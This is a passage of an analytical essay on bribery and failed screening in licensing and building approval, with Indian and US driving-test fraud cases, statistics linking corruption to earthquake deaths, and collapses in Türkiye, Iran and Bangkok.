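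This is roughly what the verifiability explanation predicts. Once a recording could show that somebody had driven properly, the fraud shifted to who was driving. Police raids on Punjab's transport offices and test centres in April 2025 led to 24 arrests, according to an agency report carried by LatestLY. That August, the state's anti-corruption police arrested a motor vehicle inspector and three others over fake heavy-vehicle licences, according to 5 Dariya News' *Vigilance Bureau busts RTA-State Driving Centre nexus* (2025). These are arrests, not convictions. But the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *State Revenues for the period ended March 2024* (2025) reports that an inspection of four other tracks found there was still an opportunity for fraud. Face-recognition cameras were missing, no inspector was monitoring the tests at two of the tracks, and weeds had grown over three.

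Applicants can also get a licence somewhere with a weaker test. DeshGujarat's *Licence without test* (2026) describes people in Gujarat, which has introduced AI-based driving tests, using agents to get permanent licences from other states, often without any test. They then transfer the licences home as a change of address. The local office checks the address documents but not the applicant's driving before approving the transfer. Officials are believed to have found more than 150 such licences, which is a small number for a state of Gujarat's size but includes only those detected.

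The written test for a learner's licence has had similar trouble. Madhya Pradesh introduced webcam monitoring on 27 October 2026, with five face-movement checks to prevent impersonation. Within about a week, agents in Indore were allegedly selling ways around it for Rs 1,200 to 1,500, according to Free Press Journal's *₹1,200 To ₹1,500 Buys Alleged Shortcut To Learning Licences* (2026). The newspaper's reporters obtained two licences said to have been issued that way.

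In 2024, auditors in Bihar, in eastern India, went to driving-test sites with transport officials and compared who turned up with the licensing database's records for the same days (Comptroller and Auditor General of India, *Functioning of District Transport Offices in Bihar*, 2025). Of 903 applicants for an ordinary driving licence, 10 turned up for the test and 856 got licences. For heavy vehicles, one test took place and 73 people got licences. At least 846 of the 893 absent applicants for ordinary licences were therefore approved without anyone seeing them drive, a pass rate of about 95% that cannot have depended on their skill. The automated test centre in Patna, the state capital, was also passing people who had not met the mandatory standards.

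The audit summary does not allege bribery, so Bihar is firm evidence that a check had stopped screening but weaker evidence of why. It also exposes a gap in the verifiability explanation. Attendance at a driving test is about as easy to verify as a requirement can be, yet the offices recorded false passes even on days when auditors were there counting. Easy verification is evidently not enough to deter anyone if superiors rarely check or do nothing about what they find. Regular backchecks, in which a second party repeats the measurement unannounced, would at least address the lack of checking.

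## Truck licences sold in Illinois and Massachusetts

Most of the men who got licences in the Delhi study had paid to avoid the test. Buying a pass seems to have been much rarer in Illinois and Massachusetts, where federal prosecutors won convictions against examiners who sold passes to truck drivers.

American drivers of heavy trucks and buses need a commercial driver's licence (CDL). Each state runs its own tests, which must meet minimum federal standards. In the skills test, an applicant inspects a vehicle, performs basic manoeuvres and drives on an open road. In Massachusetts the pass rate was between 41% and 48% in each year from 2019 to 2022 (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Former Massachusetts State Police Sergeant Sentenced to Six Years in Prison*, 2025). Because the test is so hard to pass, people who cannot drive a truck have a good reason to pay a bribe.

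### Who buys a pass when the test is honest

Suppose 1,000 people apply, half of whom can drive a truck, and the state uses the honest but imperfect test from the earlier example, which passes 90% of those who can drive and 10% of those who can't. A licence is worth $10,000 to each applicant. A guaranteed pass raises a capable driver's chance from 90% to 100%, so it is worth at most $1,000, and less if he can retake the test. It raises the chance of someone who can't drive a truck from 10% to 100%, which is worth $9,000. If an examiner charges $1,200 for a guaranteed pass, only applicants who can't drive a truck will buy one.

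The table compares three cases. In the first, nobody pays a bribe. In the second, 50 of the unable applicants buy a pass and everyone else takes the honest test. In the third, the examiner fails half of all applicants at random, and everyone who fails then pays.

| | Nobody pays | 50 unable applicants pay | Random failing, and all who fail pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences issued | 500 | 545 | 1,000 |
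| Share of licences bought | 0% | 9% | 50% |
| Licence-holders who cannot drive a truck | 50 | 95 | 500 |
| Share of those who bought their licence | – | 53% | 50% |
| Screening power | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0 |

In the second case, 9% of the licences account for more than half of the licence-holders who cannot drive. The test still stops most applicants who cannot drive, so its screening power falls only a little, but the number of unqualified drivers nearly doubles. The state could deal with most of the problem by tracing and retesting the 50 buyers.

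That would not work in the third case, which resembles Delhi, where able drivers paid bribes because examiners failed people arbitrarily. In such a case, a bought licence is no worse a sign of driving ability than any other, so the state would have to retest everybody.

The argument depends on each applicant deciding for himself whether to pay and knowing roughly how well he drives. An employer or driving school that buys passes for everyone it sends will buy some for good drivers. A good driver who reads little English might also pay to get past the written test. A few such buyers make little difference. If 10 of the 50 could drive, the other 40 would still be nearly half of the 86 unqualified licence-holders.

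### How Illinois examiners sold passes

The Illinois Secretary of State's office issues driving licences. George Ryan, who later became governor, ran the office from 1991 to 1999. During the 1990s, employees at several of its test centres took cash to pass applicants for commercial licences. *Evaluating Commercial Driver's License Program Vulnerabilities* (2000), a Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration review of licensing in Illinois and Florida, reports that the bribes often came from "sponsors" who brought the applicants in. The review panel noted that a single employee could potentially take an application, give both the written and skills tests, and issue the licence. A sponsor might therefore need to bribe only one person.

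Individual bribes could be small. One examiner, Evelyn Huszar, pleaded guilty to collecting more than $24,000 from unqualified applicants and driving school owners. The US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Former State Licensing Examiner Sentenced in Illinois CDL Case* (2001) puts the number of bribes in the hundreds, so they probably averaged little more than $100 each.

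Examiners sold licences at least partly because they felt they had to raise campaign contributions for Ryan, according to *Summary of Selected Matters* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, 2012). They did not keep all the money, so the people at the top of the office stood to lose contributions if anyone stopped the sales.

Other applicants went to Florida, where the state let private companies give the skills test, and then exchanged their Florida licences for Illinois ones. Mark Winniczek, an instructor at a truck-driving school in Tampa, admitted helping at least 1,000 truckers from around the country get licences illegally. He charged them $800 to $1,300 each, of which the examiner got $200, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General. Two other men charged applicants $2,000 each to drive them from Chicago to Florida, where an examiner passed them for $400. Many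 of those applicants never drove a truck during the test, the Inspector General's office reported in *Illinois Man Sentenced in CDL Probe* (2002).

The Florida trade is probably the best evidence from the Illinois case that buyers selected themselves. Someone who expected to pass at home would have little reason to pay $2,000 and travel to another state for a test. But it doesn't show whether the buyers were bad drivers or just expected to fail the written test.

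### Operation Safe Road

In September 1998 the U.S. Attorney in Chicago launched Operation Safe Road, a criminal investigation of the licence sales. By December 2003 prosecutors had charged 66 people, at least 30 of them current or former state employees or officials, and had convicted 59 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, *U.S. Indicts Former Illinois Gov. George Ryan for Alleged Public Corruption*, 2003). By 2012 convictions had reached 75. Not all of these people had sold or bought licences, because the investigation had expanded into state contracts and other political corruption.

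Ryan was the most prominent of them. In April 2006 a jury found him guilty of racketeering conspiracy, mail and tax fraud, and lying to investigators. That September a judge sentenced him to six and a half years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions.

The verdict does not establish that Ryan took money for a licence. Much of the case concerned gifts and payments from associates who profited from state contracts and leases. In a later appeal ruling, *George Ryan v. USA*, Easterbrook (2012) explained that the trial judge had also told the jury it could convict Ryan of mail fraud either for accepting bribes or for concealing payments that created a conflict of interest.

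### The Willis crash

In November 1994, near Milwaukee, part of the mudflap and tail-light assembly fell off a truck driven by Ricardo Guzman and caused an accident that killed six children of Duane and Janet Willis.

Guzman got his Illinois commercial licence in 1992 from Marion Seibel, a supervisor at the McCook test centre outside Chicago, according to a spokesman for Ryan quoted in the Transport Topics article *Another Illinois State Worker Is Charged in CDL Fraud Scandal*. The spokesman said there was no evidence that Guzman had obtained it illegally.

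Such evidence emerged in September 1999, when prosecutors said that George Velasco, another former McCook supervisor, had given Guzman a special oral exam. The next day Velasco pleaded guilty to passing truck drivers in return for bribes and political contributions, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Illinois CDL Scandal Tied To Fatal Crash* (1999). Later that month Gonzalo Mendoza, an executive at the trucking company that employed Guzman, signed a plea agreement in which he said he had arranged a passing grade for Guzman and paid bribes to fix more than 80 tests, according to the magazine's *Driver In Fatal Accident May Have Had Bogus CDL* (1999).

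Mendoza then testified that he had bribed officials so that Guzman would pass. Guzman invoked his right not to incriminate himself when questioned about his licence, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

Mendoza's account is strong evidence that somebody paid for Guzman's pass. He was admitting to a crime and repeated the account in testimony, though people who make plea deals have reasons to tell prosecutors what they want to hear. His account doesn't show that Guzman would have failed an honest test. Mendoza had more than 80 tests to fix and may have paid routinely, without finding out which drivers needed the help. He could also have paid without Guzman knowing.

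The link between the bribe and the deaths is also an inference. Inspecting the vehicle is part of the skills test, so a driver who had passed it honestly might have been more likely to notice a loose part. But parts also fall off trucks whose drivers got their licences honestly. Unsafe drivers also didn't always need a bribe to get a licence. In March 1999 a truck and a passenger train collided at Bourbonnais, Illinois, killing 11 people. The truck driver had a hardship licence, which the state had issued after suspending his driving privileges for repeated traffic violations.

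The Willis crash gave the state an early chance to stop the sales. According to Heavy Duty Trucking (1998), Russell Sonneveld, a state investigator, began to suspect payoffs after the crash, and federal officials later subpoenaed him to testify about being ordered to drop a licence investigation. In Ryan's indictment, prosecutors alleged that his office's investigators had heard in the month of the crash that Guzman's licence might be illegal. In December Ryan's chief of staff recommended dismissing or reassigning most of the investigators, and Ryan agreed. Most had gone by June 1995. Prosecutors said the aim was to discourage inquiries into improper fund-raising. The guilty verdict on the racketeering charge does not confirm each of these allegations, but Operation Safe Road did not start until nearly four years after the crash.

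### What the Illinois retests found

By the summer of 1999, Illinois had made 3,400 commercial drivers retake tests they had taken at the centres under investigation, according to Transport Topics' *Illinois to Retest More CDL Holders*. By April 2001, Jesse White, Ryan's successor as Secretary of State, had retested 1,752 drivers who might have got their licences through bribes, most of them commercial drivers. About a third failed or refused to take the test, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

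About a third of the 1,752 drivers failed the retest, which is a lot, but far fewer than we would expect from the self-selection argument. If none of them could drive, a retest as accurate as the one in the example would have failed 90% of them. For only a third to fail such a test, about 70% must have been able to drive by the time they took it.

There are several possible reasons. Many of the suspects may never have bought a licence, since the state sometimes retested every student connected with a corrupt driving school, as the DOT Office of Inspector General noted in *Former Driver's License Examiner Pleads Guilty* (2001). Some buyers may have learned on the job. Or schools and employers may have paid for good and bad drivers alike. On the other hand, some of those who refused a retest may have been able to pass it. The figure therefore doesn't show what share of buyers would have failed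 when they paid.

The evidence on crashes is thinner still. Prosecutors gave the state the names of 80 immigrants they suspected of paying up to $1,200 for a licence. At least 10 of the 80 had been in accidents since 1997, but without the rate for similar drivers we can't tell whether that is high. The federal review panel concluded that improper testing in Illinois and Florida had made the roads less safe. This is plausible, but the panel's summary contains no comparison of crash rates.

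### "Golden" applicants in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts examiners discussed applicants by text message, which provides better evidence of what they knew. Sergeant Gary Cederquist ran the State Police unit that gave the skills tests. Between February 2019 and January 2023, he and his colleagues arranged passes for at least three dozen applicants, whom they called "golden", regardless of how they performed. One trooper, Calvin Butner, passed three people who had failed and five who had not taken the test at all, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Former Massachusetts State Trooper Sentenced to Prison for Conspiracy to Falsify* (2025).

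Six of the applicants were state troopers. Four of them drove around the test site with Scott Camara, a truck-driving school employee, in a truck cab with no trailer. That vehicle did not qualify for the test, so Camara entered the details of a nonexistent trailer on their forms, according to the same office's *Rehoboth Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Falsify CDL Test Scores and Perjury* (2025).

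Cederquist's rewards were mostly goods. His friend Eric Mathison, who worked for a water company that needed licensed drivers, delivered bottled water, iced tea, coffee and sweets worth $8,300 to the examiners' office trailer. Cederquist also got a new driveway worth over $10,000. Prosecutors said the co-owner of an asphalt company supplied the asphalt, and that his son got a licence without taking the test, according to Murphy (2025), in *Retired Massachusetts State Police sergeant guilty of extortion, rigging license tests*.

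Prosecutors also listed a snowblower worth nearly $2,000 and a $750 granite post and mailbox among the bribes, but the jury acquitted Cederquist of extorting them. The judge ordered him to pay $18,300 in restitution, the combined value of the water company's goods and a $10,000 driveway.

Prosecutors charged six people in January 2024. The four guilty pleas, the verdict on Cederquist and all the sentences came in 2025.

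| Defendant | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Cederquist | Sergeant in charge of the unit | Guilty on 48 counts, not guilty on 9; six years in prison and a $30,000 fine |
| Eric Mathison | Water company employee | Guilty plea; a year and a day in prison |
| Calvin Butner | Trooper | Guilty plea; three months in prison |
| Perry Mendes | Trooper | Guilty plea; one month in prison |
| Scott Camara | Driving school employee | Guilty plea; one month in prison |
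| Joel Rogers | Trooper | Agreement to drop the charges if he meets certain conditions |

The text messages fit the self-selection argument fairly well. Cederquist wrote that one of the water company's applicants "should have failed about 10 times already", and Butner called another applicant a "total mess". These examiners knew they were passing bad drivers. Cederquist told Mathison that his boss "owes big time" for the first applicant, so he may have felt that a worse driver called for a bigger favour, but a few more cases of water would not have deterred the company.

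Prosecutors picked the most damning messages, though, and some of the golden applicants, including the six troopers and relatives of police officers, got their passes through connections rather than payment. A pass given as a favour is not a purchased approval, and the applicant may have accepted it simply to save the trouble of a test. Nobody knows how many of the troopers could have passed the test.

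In February 2024 the Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles said it had identified 26 people who had not passed the commercial licence test properly. It downgraded them to ordinary car licences and told them they would have to retake and pass every test to regain their commercial ones. The registry knew of no crashes involving them, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fox News, but the lack of known crashes among only 26 drivers is weak evidence that they were safe.

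The buyers in both prosecutions may also have been worse drivers than typical buyers, because an examiner who sold passes only to drivers who were nearly good enough would be much harder to catch.

### Retesting everyone who skipped the test

A separate scandal over ordinary car licences in Massachusetts comes closer to providing a failure rate. From April 2018, two examiners in Brockton gave passing scores to about 2,100 people who had not taken a road test. The registry fired both examiners and two other employees, according to WBUR's *4 RMV workers fired for issuing 2,100 licenses without tests* (2022), and then called the drivers back for a road test. WHDH, a Boston television station, reported that 693 (65%) of the 1,074 drivers who took the test in February 2022 failed, and that more than 800 others did not take it.

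The failure rate would have been about 37% if everyone who stayed away would have passed, and about 80% if they would all have failed. Many of these people had held a licence for months or years by then, so more might have failed when they first got it. A large share of the people who skipped this test could not pass it, whether or not any of them paid.

Even so, the Brockton figures don't show that bad drivers sought out examiners who would pass them. Many ordinary learners fail their first road test, and if half of them do, a random group would not have done much better than this one.

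## Building inspections and earthquake collapses

Illinois and Massachusetts could retest suspect drivers. A city that doubts its building inspectors cannot retest buildings as easily. It can drill into a few walls, but only a strong earthquake fully tests whether a block of flats can survive one. An earthquake is also an independent test, because the shaking does not depend on who approved the building or why.

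Some researchers have compared countries' earthquake deaths with how corrupt each country seems to be. Engineers and prosecutors have instead examined the remains of particular buildings.

### The 83% figure

The best-known statistic on corruption and earthquakes comes from *Corruption kills*, a short *Nature* article by Ambraseys and Bilham (2011). They calculated that about 83% of deaths from building collapse in earthquakes since 1980 occurred in countries more corrupt than their income would predict.

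Poor countries tend to be corrupt and also have less money for steel and engineers, so Ambraseys and Bilham asked how corrupt each country was for its income. They took its score on Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, which runs from 0 (highly corrupt) to 10 (no perceived corruption), and its average income per head from 1960 to 2009. A regression line through all the countries gave the score to expect at each level of income. They then worked out

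expectation index = actual score − score expected from income

A country that scores 3 when its income predicts a score of 4 has an index of −1, which means it is more corrupt than expected. The index ran from about −2 to +3.

The death figures come from a new catalogue, compiled from original sources such as government reports, that separates people killed by collapsing dwellings from those killed by tsunamis, landslides and fires. Collapsing dwellings had killed an average of 18,300 people a year since 1980, or roughly 550,000 in all. About five in six of them died in countries with a negative index, meaning countries more corrupt than their incomes predict. Chile and New Zealand, which are less corrupt than predicted, had few deaths.

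### Problems with the inference

We can't tell whether 83% is high without knowing what share of the people exposed to strong shaking lived in those same countries, and the article doesn't give that share.

| Share of exposed people who lived in the more corrupt countries | Death rate there, relative to the other countries |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.9 times as high |
| 70% | 2.1 times as high |
| 83% | the same |
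| 90% | about half as high |

If 83% of the exposed people lived in the unexpectedly corrupt countries, we would see the same statistic even if corruption made no difference.

A few disasters also account for most of the deaths. *Why Do People Die in Earthquakes?*, a World Bank paper (Kenny 2009), cites an estimate that ten earthquakes caused about 80% of the million earthquake deaths of the previous fifty years. The 2008 Sichuan earthquake killed more than 70,000 people. A disaster of that size could move the 83% figure by more than ten percentage points, depending on whether the country it struck lay just above or below the regression line. The death tolls are also uncertain. Ambraseys and Bilham found estimates for the 2010 Haiti earthquake ranging from under 85,000 to 300,000.

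Subtracting expected corruption does not remove the effect of poverty either. Most of the deaths were in countries that were both unexpectedly corrupt and poor, and Ambraseys and Bilham accept that their correlation cannot separate the two. Kenny's alternative explanation is that safe construction requires money and skill. He cites an estimate that earthquake resistance adds about 8% to the cost of a school in a developing country. Reinforced concrete is also hard to build well, and is more likely than lighter materials to kill occupants if it collapses.

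The index also began only in 1995, but as Ambraseys and Bilham point out, the corruption that matters is corruption at the time the building went up. They assumed that scores for 1980–95 would have been similar. Even if they were right, a block that fell in 1985 may have been built in the 1960s.

They treat old buildings rather unevenly. Japan is rich and has little corruption but had many deaths, which they attribute to older structures in Kobe that predated its earthquake code. That explanation is fair, since Kenny reports that Kobe buildings built after the code was revised in 1981 were far less likely to collapse in the 1995 earthquake. But other countries have old buildings too, and their collapse might be equally weak evidence about whether inspectors were honest.

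Finally, the comparison includes no direct observations of bribes or inspections. Many of the dead probably lived in houses that had never been inspected. Kenny cites an estimate that about half the people in developing countries live in earthen dwellings. After the 2015 Nepal earthquake, Global Anticorruption Blog's *Death by Corruption* drew on press reports from Kathmandu to blame builders who had used bribes to evade the building code. A reader replied that most of the damage was to old mud houses, and that rural areas had no building code to evade. A blog comment is weak evidence, but the objection is serious, and the 83% figure does not rule it out.

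### Better-controlled studies

Escaleras, Anbarci and Register took a more careful approach in *Public Sector Corruption and Natural Disasters* (2006; journal version 2007), analysing 344 major earthquakes in 42 countries between 1975 and 2003. They used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that are mostly small but occasionally enormous. They adjusted for each earthquake's magnitude and distance from population centres, and for the country's earthquake frequency and level of development. They also tried to allow for the possibility that other factors influence both corruption and the death toll.

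More corrupt countries still had more deaths from a given earthquake, and the relationship was statistically significant. This is much better evidence than the 83% figure because it compares similar earthquakes. However, the effective sample size is closer to the 42 countries than to the 344 earthquakes, because earthquakes in the same country hit many of the same buildings, approved by the same offices.

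Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper (2011), in *Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention*, also found higher mortality in more corrupt countries. They add that countries with frequent earthquakes lose fewer people, because prevention is useful more often there. But Kenny cites earlier work by Escaleras and her co-authors that found no fewer deaths per earthquake in areas with more frequent earthquakes.

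A later paper, confusingly also called *Corruption Kills*, covers all natural disasters from 1980 to 2020. In it Cevik and Jalles (2023) conclude that the most corrupt countries suffer six times as many disaster deaths per head as the least corrupt. Their own estimates don't seem to support this. The coefficient on corruption is about 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 6, with deaths measured in logarithms. The gap between the two ends of the scale is then

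exp(0.0207 × 6) ≈ 1.13

or about 13% more deaths. Unless they rescaled the index without mentioning it, the sixfold figure looks like a mistake. Their separate result for the poorest countries rests on 25 observations from seven countries, and the model fits those perfectly, which usually means that it has too many variables for so little data.

A deeper problem with using this paper as evidence about inspectors is its one-year lag. Cevik and Jalles compare each country with itself in other years, using the previous year's corruption score, but inspectors approved only a small fraction of the buildings now standing in that previous year. If a change in corruption affects deaths a year later, it probably does so through something that acts faster, such as rescue work, hospitals or the distribution of aid.

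The study closest to approvals is Breen, Gillanders and McMullan's *Corruption, homelessness and disasters* (2023). They used World Bank surveys that asked firms whether officials had expected or requested a gift when they applied for a construction permit. Asking firms avoids a problem with perception indices, where experts may rate a country as corrupt because they have seen its buildings collapse on the news. Across 73 disasters in 42 countries, more people were left homeless where bribery over construction permits was more common. Once the researchers accounted for construction bribery, bribery in general was no longer significantly associated with homelessness, as we would expect if bad buildings were the problem.

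Only about six of those disasters (8%) were earthquakes, however. Most of the firms were manufacturers or service companies, whose permits had little to do with housing. The estimated effect is also implausibly large for permit bribery alone. Each extra percentage point of firms reporting construction bribes went with 15% more homeless people, so a difference of ten points would imply four times as many.

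Many studies in this field, including those by Breen and colleagues and by Cevik and Jalles, use a database that lists only disasters causing substantial harm. In a literature review, *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters*, Tol (2021) explains that this is a problem because a country whose buildings all stay up may have no disaster to list. This would tend to hide some of the benefit of good government, so it is more likely to weaken the observed link with corruption than to create a false one.

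Together, these studies make it fairly likely that corrupt countries lose more people in earthquakes than equally poor but less corrupt ones. They don't show how many of those people died because an inspector took a bribe. The same correlation would appear if corrupt governments stole from school-building budgets, appointed unqualified engineers and never sent anyone to the site.

### Marmara, 1999

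The Marmara (or İzmit) earthquake of August 1999 killed more than 17,000 people in north-western Türkiye. Kenny writes that researchers blamed problems including badly built concrete frames, concrete diluted with too much sand, and construction close to fault lines.

The building permit process should have confirmed that the design met the earthquake code and the site was suitable, and supervision should have confirmed that the builder followed the design. Both evidently failed on a large scale. In the blog post *Death By Corruption*, earthquake researcher Hussain (2014) says half of the structures in the damage zone had breached building regulations. His figure comes from an industry report rather than an engineering survey, so it may be rough.

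If about half the buildings in a city break the rules, we should not be surprised when a collapsed building turns out to have broken them. To link violations to collapses, investigators would need to show that fallen buildings broke the rules more often, or more seriously, than those that stood. They would therefore have to examine the standing buildings too, which attract far less attention from prosecutors. The same gap appeared in Delhi, where researchers tested many more men who had got licences than men who had not.

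The Global Anticorruption Blog summarises work by the criminologist Penny Green, who described Turkish politicians looking for bribes, builders rushing to make a profit, and strong demand for cheap housing. The summary explains how the system worked, but doesn't identify who paid whom to approve a particular block. Cheap housing would have been hard to build to code even with honest officials, so some of the breaches probably didn't require a bribe.

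### New buildings in 2023

Türkiye brought in stricter building rules after 1999. On 6 February 2023, two very large earthquakes struck southern Türkiye within about nine hours, killing more than 50,000 people there. Many commentators took the destruction as proof that the new rules had not been enforced.

Newer buildings seem to have collapsed less often than older ones in at least one badly hit province, Kahramanmaraş. The earthquake news site Temblor reports a study in which about 97% of the collapsed buildings there dated from before a major update of the code in 1997. According to *Revealing risk preferences* (2024), 52% of homes across the affected provinces dated from after 2001, so an old housing stock doesn't explain why nearly all the collapsed buildings were old.

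If Kahramanmaraş had a similar mix, newer buildings held 52% of the homes but accounted for only about 3% of the collapses. A newer building would then have been roughly one thirty-fifth as likely to collapse as an older one. This comparison is crude because it sets a share of homes against a share of buildings, and newer blocks tend to be bigger. But even if newer buildings held three times as many homes each, they would still have been about a twelfth as likely to collapse.

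This doesn't measure screening power, because it leaves out the buildings that inspectors refused. Newer buildings also benefit from a better code and younger concrete. But a strict code would have saved nobody if every builder had ignored it, so either the checks had some effect or many builders complied without them. The newer blocks that fell killed people and deserve the attention they got, but their collapse doesn't show that approval had become worthless.

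The opposite seems to have happened in western Iran. After an earthquake in Kermanshah Province in November 2017, *Earthquake in Western Iran* reported that over 70% of the destroyed buildings were less than five years old, although most buildings in the area were old. The destroyed newer buildings were new or renovated and were supposed to meet the national code. If the figure is correct, official approval there did not indicate that a building was safe, and may even have indicated that it was less safe. However, the finding comes from a brief report based on official documents and a field visit. Shaking can also vary a lot between neighbourhoods, so the new estates may have been where it was strongest. The report attributes the destruction to disregard for the code and does not link that disregard to bribes.

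*Never on the stand*, an article in The New Arab, reports the account of a man named İnegöllü, who lost relatives in Antakya, one of the Turkish cities worst hit by the 2023 earthquakes. He said the municipality had checked nothing before licensing buildings on risky ground beside the river. If he is right, nobody needed to bribe an inspector to overlook problems, because there was no inspection. The article argues that Turkish officials have faced no consequences for earthquake deaths. Trials that leave out the officials are unlikely to reveal whether anyone bribed them.

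### Approval for an official fee

Türkiye also had a legal way to get an unsafe building approved. In 2018 the government offered an amnesty for buildings that broke planning or construction rules. Owners paid the state a fee and received a certificate that made the building legal.

Oya Özarslan, who chairs Transparency International's Turkish branch, wrote after the 2023 earthquakes that the scheme involved no earthquake screening, left compliance with building standards to the owners, and was open even to buildings already under demolition orders. Her article is advocacy, but these claims about how the scheme worked would be easy to refute if they were wrong.

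Applicants paid an official fee, so these approvals were not bought with bribes. By design, anyone who applied and paid could get a certificate, whether or not the building would withstand an earthquake, so the certificates did not screen out unsafe buildings. Corruption statistics would not record this lack of screening, and a country could eliminate bribery in its building departments by selling exemptions legally.

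Turkey issued about 3.15 million zoning amnesty certificates, 294,166 of them in the ten provinces hit by the 2023 earthquakes, according to figures from Buğra Gökce quoted in Duvar English's *2019 video of Erdoğan praising zoning amnesty in quake-hit province goes viral*. These figures don't show how many certified buildings collapsed, but some have. Lincoln Daily News' *Before fatal collapse, Turkish building had skirted code* describes one that fell in the 2023 earthquakes and another in Istanbul that fell in 2019, killing 21 people.

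The zoning amnesty did its harm indirectly, because the buildings already existed. Refusing a certificate would have preserved the legal grounds for demolishing a building or forcing its owner to repair it, but would not in itself have made the building stronger. The authorities had often failed to use those grounds before. An amnesty also encourages people to build illegally and wait for the next one. In March 2023 President Erdoğan, who had praised the policy four years earlier, ruled out further amnesties, according to Duvar English's *Erdoğan expresses regret over zoning amnesties after collapsed buildings*.

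To measure the damage done by the amnesties, someone would have to compare the collapse rates of amnestied buildings and fully permitted buildings of the same age and height on the same streets. The certificates and the collapses are both on record, so a government could probably make this comparison.

### The audit office tower in Bangkok

On 28 March 2025 an earthquake in Myanmar shook Bangkok, about 1,000 km away. A 30-storey tower under construction for Thailand's State Audit Office, which checks government spending, collapsed and killed about 95 people. No other building in the city collapsed.

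Investigations by four Thai engineering institutions show unusually clearly which checks failed. Amorn Pimarnmas, an engineer on the government's fact-finding committee, explained the findings to Thai PBS Verify in *TikTok Clip Falsely Claims No One Was Held Responsible*. The collapse began in the shear walls on the first four floors. Shear walls are the thick concrete walls around the lifts and stairs that stop a tower from giving way when pushed sideways. The engineers found three underlying faults, and somebody could have caught each one at a different point.

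| Fault | When a checker could have caught it |
|---|---|
| The structural details followed outdated standards and fell short of the regulations in force | On paper, before work began |
| Steel bars joining the beams to the shear walls were anchored over too short a length | On paper if the drawings had it wrong, otherwise on site before the concrete went in |
| Concrete in the shear walls was too weak | By testing samples during construction, or by drilling out cores later |

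The drawings themselves contained the outdated details, so a site supervisor who honestly compared the walls with them would have passed that fault without a bribe. An honest supervisor could have caught the weak concrete, because checking materials is a central part of the job. Amorn said the findings were preliminary and that different parties might be responsible for different faults. Khaosod English's *17 Warrants Issued in Bangkok Fatal Building Collapse Case* (2025) reports that police also pointed to misaligned walls around the lift shaft and to steel bars that did not match the specification.

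Three consulting firms had a joint contract worth about 75 million baht (around $2 million) to supervise construction. Project documents carried the name of an engineer, Somkiat Chusangsri, but forensic examiners concluded that someone had forged his signature. If so, whoever used the documents bypassed the approver rather than corrupting him. A forged signature has the same effect on screening as a bribe that buys exemption, and it costs less, but an official who takes a bribe can still refuse a building he thinks is dangerous.

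JURIST's *Thailand court issues over 17 arrest warrants* (2025) reports that prosecutors charged 23 people and companies, including Premchai Karnasuta, who heads the main Thai contractor and has denied wrongdoing. The main charge is that the defendants caused deaths by breaking professional standards in designing, supervising or building the tower. The supervising firms and their representatives are also charged with forgery. The charges listed in The Nation's *Prosecutors charge Premchai and 17 others over SAO building collapse* (2025) do not include bribery.

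In a separate investigation, the National Anti-Corruption Commission is examining more than 70 officials, including four senior executives of the audit office, over suspected bid-rigging and abuse of office. It suspects that officials wrote the specifications to favour particular bidders at the design, construction and supervision stages, according to Thairath Online's *One-Year Anniversary of the OAG Building Collapse* (2026). If this happened, corruption in choosing the firms could have led to bad supervision, because the winning supervisors might have been incompetent or too close to the contractor, but it is different from paying someone to pass a weak wall.

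The only convictions so far are for illegally operating a business in Thailand, not for the collapse. ABC News' *A Chinese executive is convicted* (2026) reports that a Bangkok court found a Chinese executive and several Thai shareholders guilty of this offence in November 2026. The case was about Thai citizens holding shares on behalf of foreigners. The executive was a director of the Chinese contractor's Thai subsidiary. He got three years in prison and a fine of 1 million baht, according to Thai PBS (2026).

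The first prosecution witness in the main trial was due to testify in July 2026, with 62 prosecution hearings and more than 180 defence witnesses to come. The audit office has given up on a new tower for now and plans to spend about a billion baht on its old offices instead. In late November, the office promised that nobody connected with the collapse would oversee that work, according to bangkokbiznews (2026).

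### Why proof of a bribe is rare

None of these accounts of Marmara, Kermanshah, the 2023 earthquakes or the Bangkok tower identifies a proven payment for approving a building that fell. Proof that a particular inspector took money for a particular building is rare, though people often blame corruption for earthquake deaths and may well be right.

Prosecutors have little need to prove a bribe. In Bangkok, breaking professional standards can bring up to ten years in prison if it causes deaths, and engineers can show the breach from the rubble. Proving a bribe would require bank records or a witness, and the obvious witness is the builder. In Illinois, Gonzalo Mendoza made a deal with prosecutors and admitted paying to fix truck-driving tests. A builder who made a similar admission after an earthquake would give prosecutors a motive for the deaths of everyone in the building. In many cases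 the payment would also be decades old, and the inspector retired or dead.

The lack of proof doesn't show that bribes are uncommon. In the data used by Breen and colleagues, an average of 32% of firms applying for construction permits said officials expected a gift, and in one case the figure was 78%. What the firms got for the money is unknown. Some surely paid to speed up approval, since delay costs a developer interest every week.

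Builders do have a financial motive to pay for more than speed. If earthquake resistance adds around 8% to costs, as in Kenny's school example, leaving it out of a building the size of the Bangkok tower would save about 170 million baht. That is more than twice the value of the supervisors' whole contract, so a dishonest builder could offer them a bribe equal to their entire fee and still come out well ahead. Nobody has shown that this happened in Bangkok, and the 8% may not apply to towers.

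Buildings can also collapse in earthquakes for reasons other than bribery. In 1999 and 2000 the Indian state of Gujarat built over 6,000 school buildings from precast parts that were weak in earthquakes, according to a study that Kenny cites. Three-quarters of them collapsed or were seriously damaged in the 2001 earthquake. A bad design used thousands of times is enough to explain this. Özarslan also mentions conflicts of interest between Turkish construction firms and the firms that inspect their work, which can make an inspector lenient even if he takes no bribes.

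These differences matter much more for reform than for the people inside the buildings. Prosecuting bribe-takers would not have made Gujarat's schools safer. Paying inspectors more would not have stopped a forger, and neither measure would have affected the Turkish amnesty.

### How a defect stays hidden for decades

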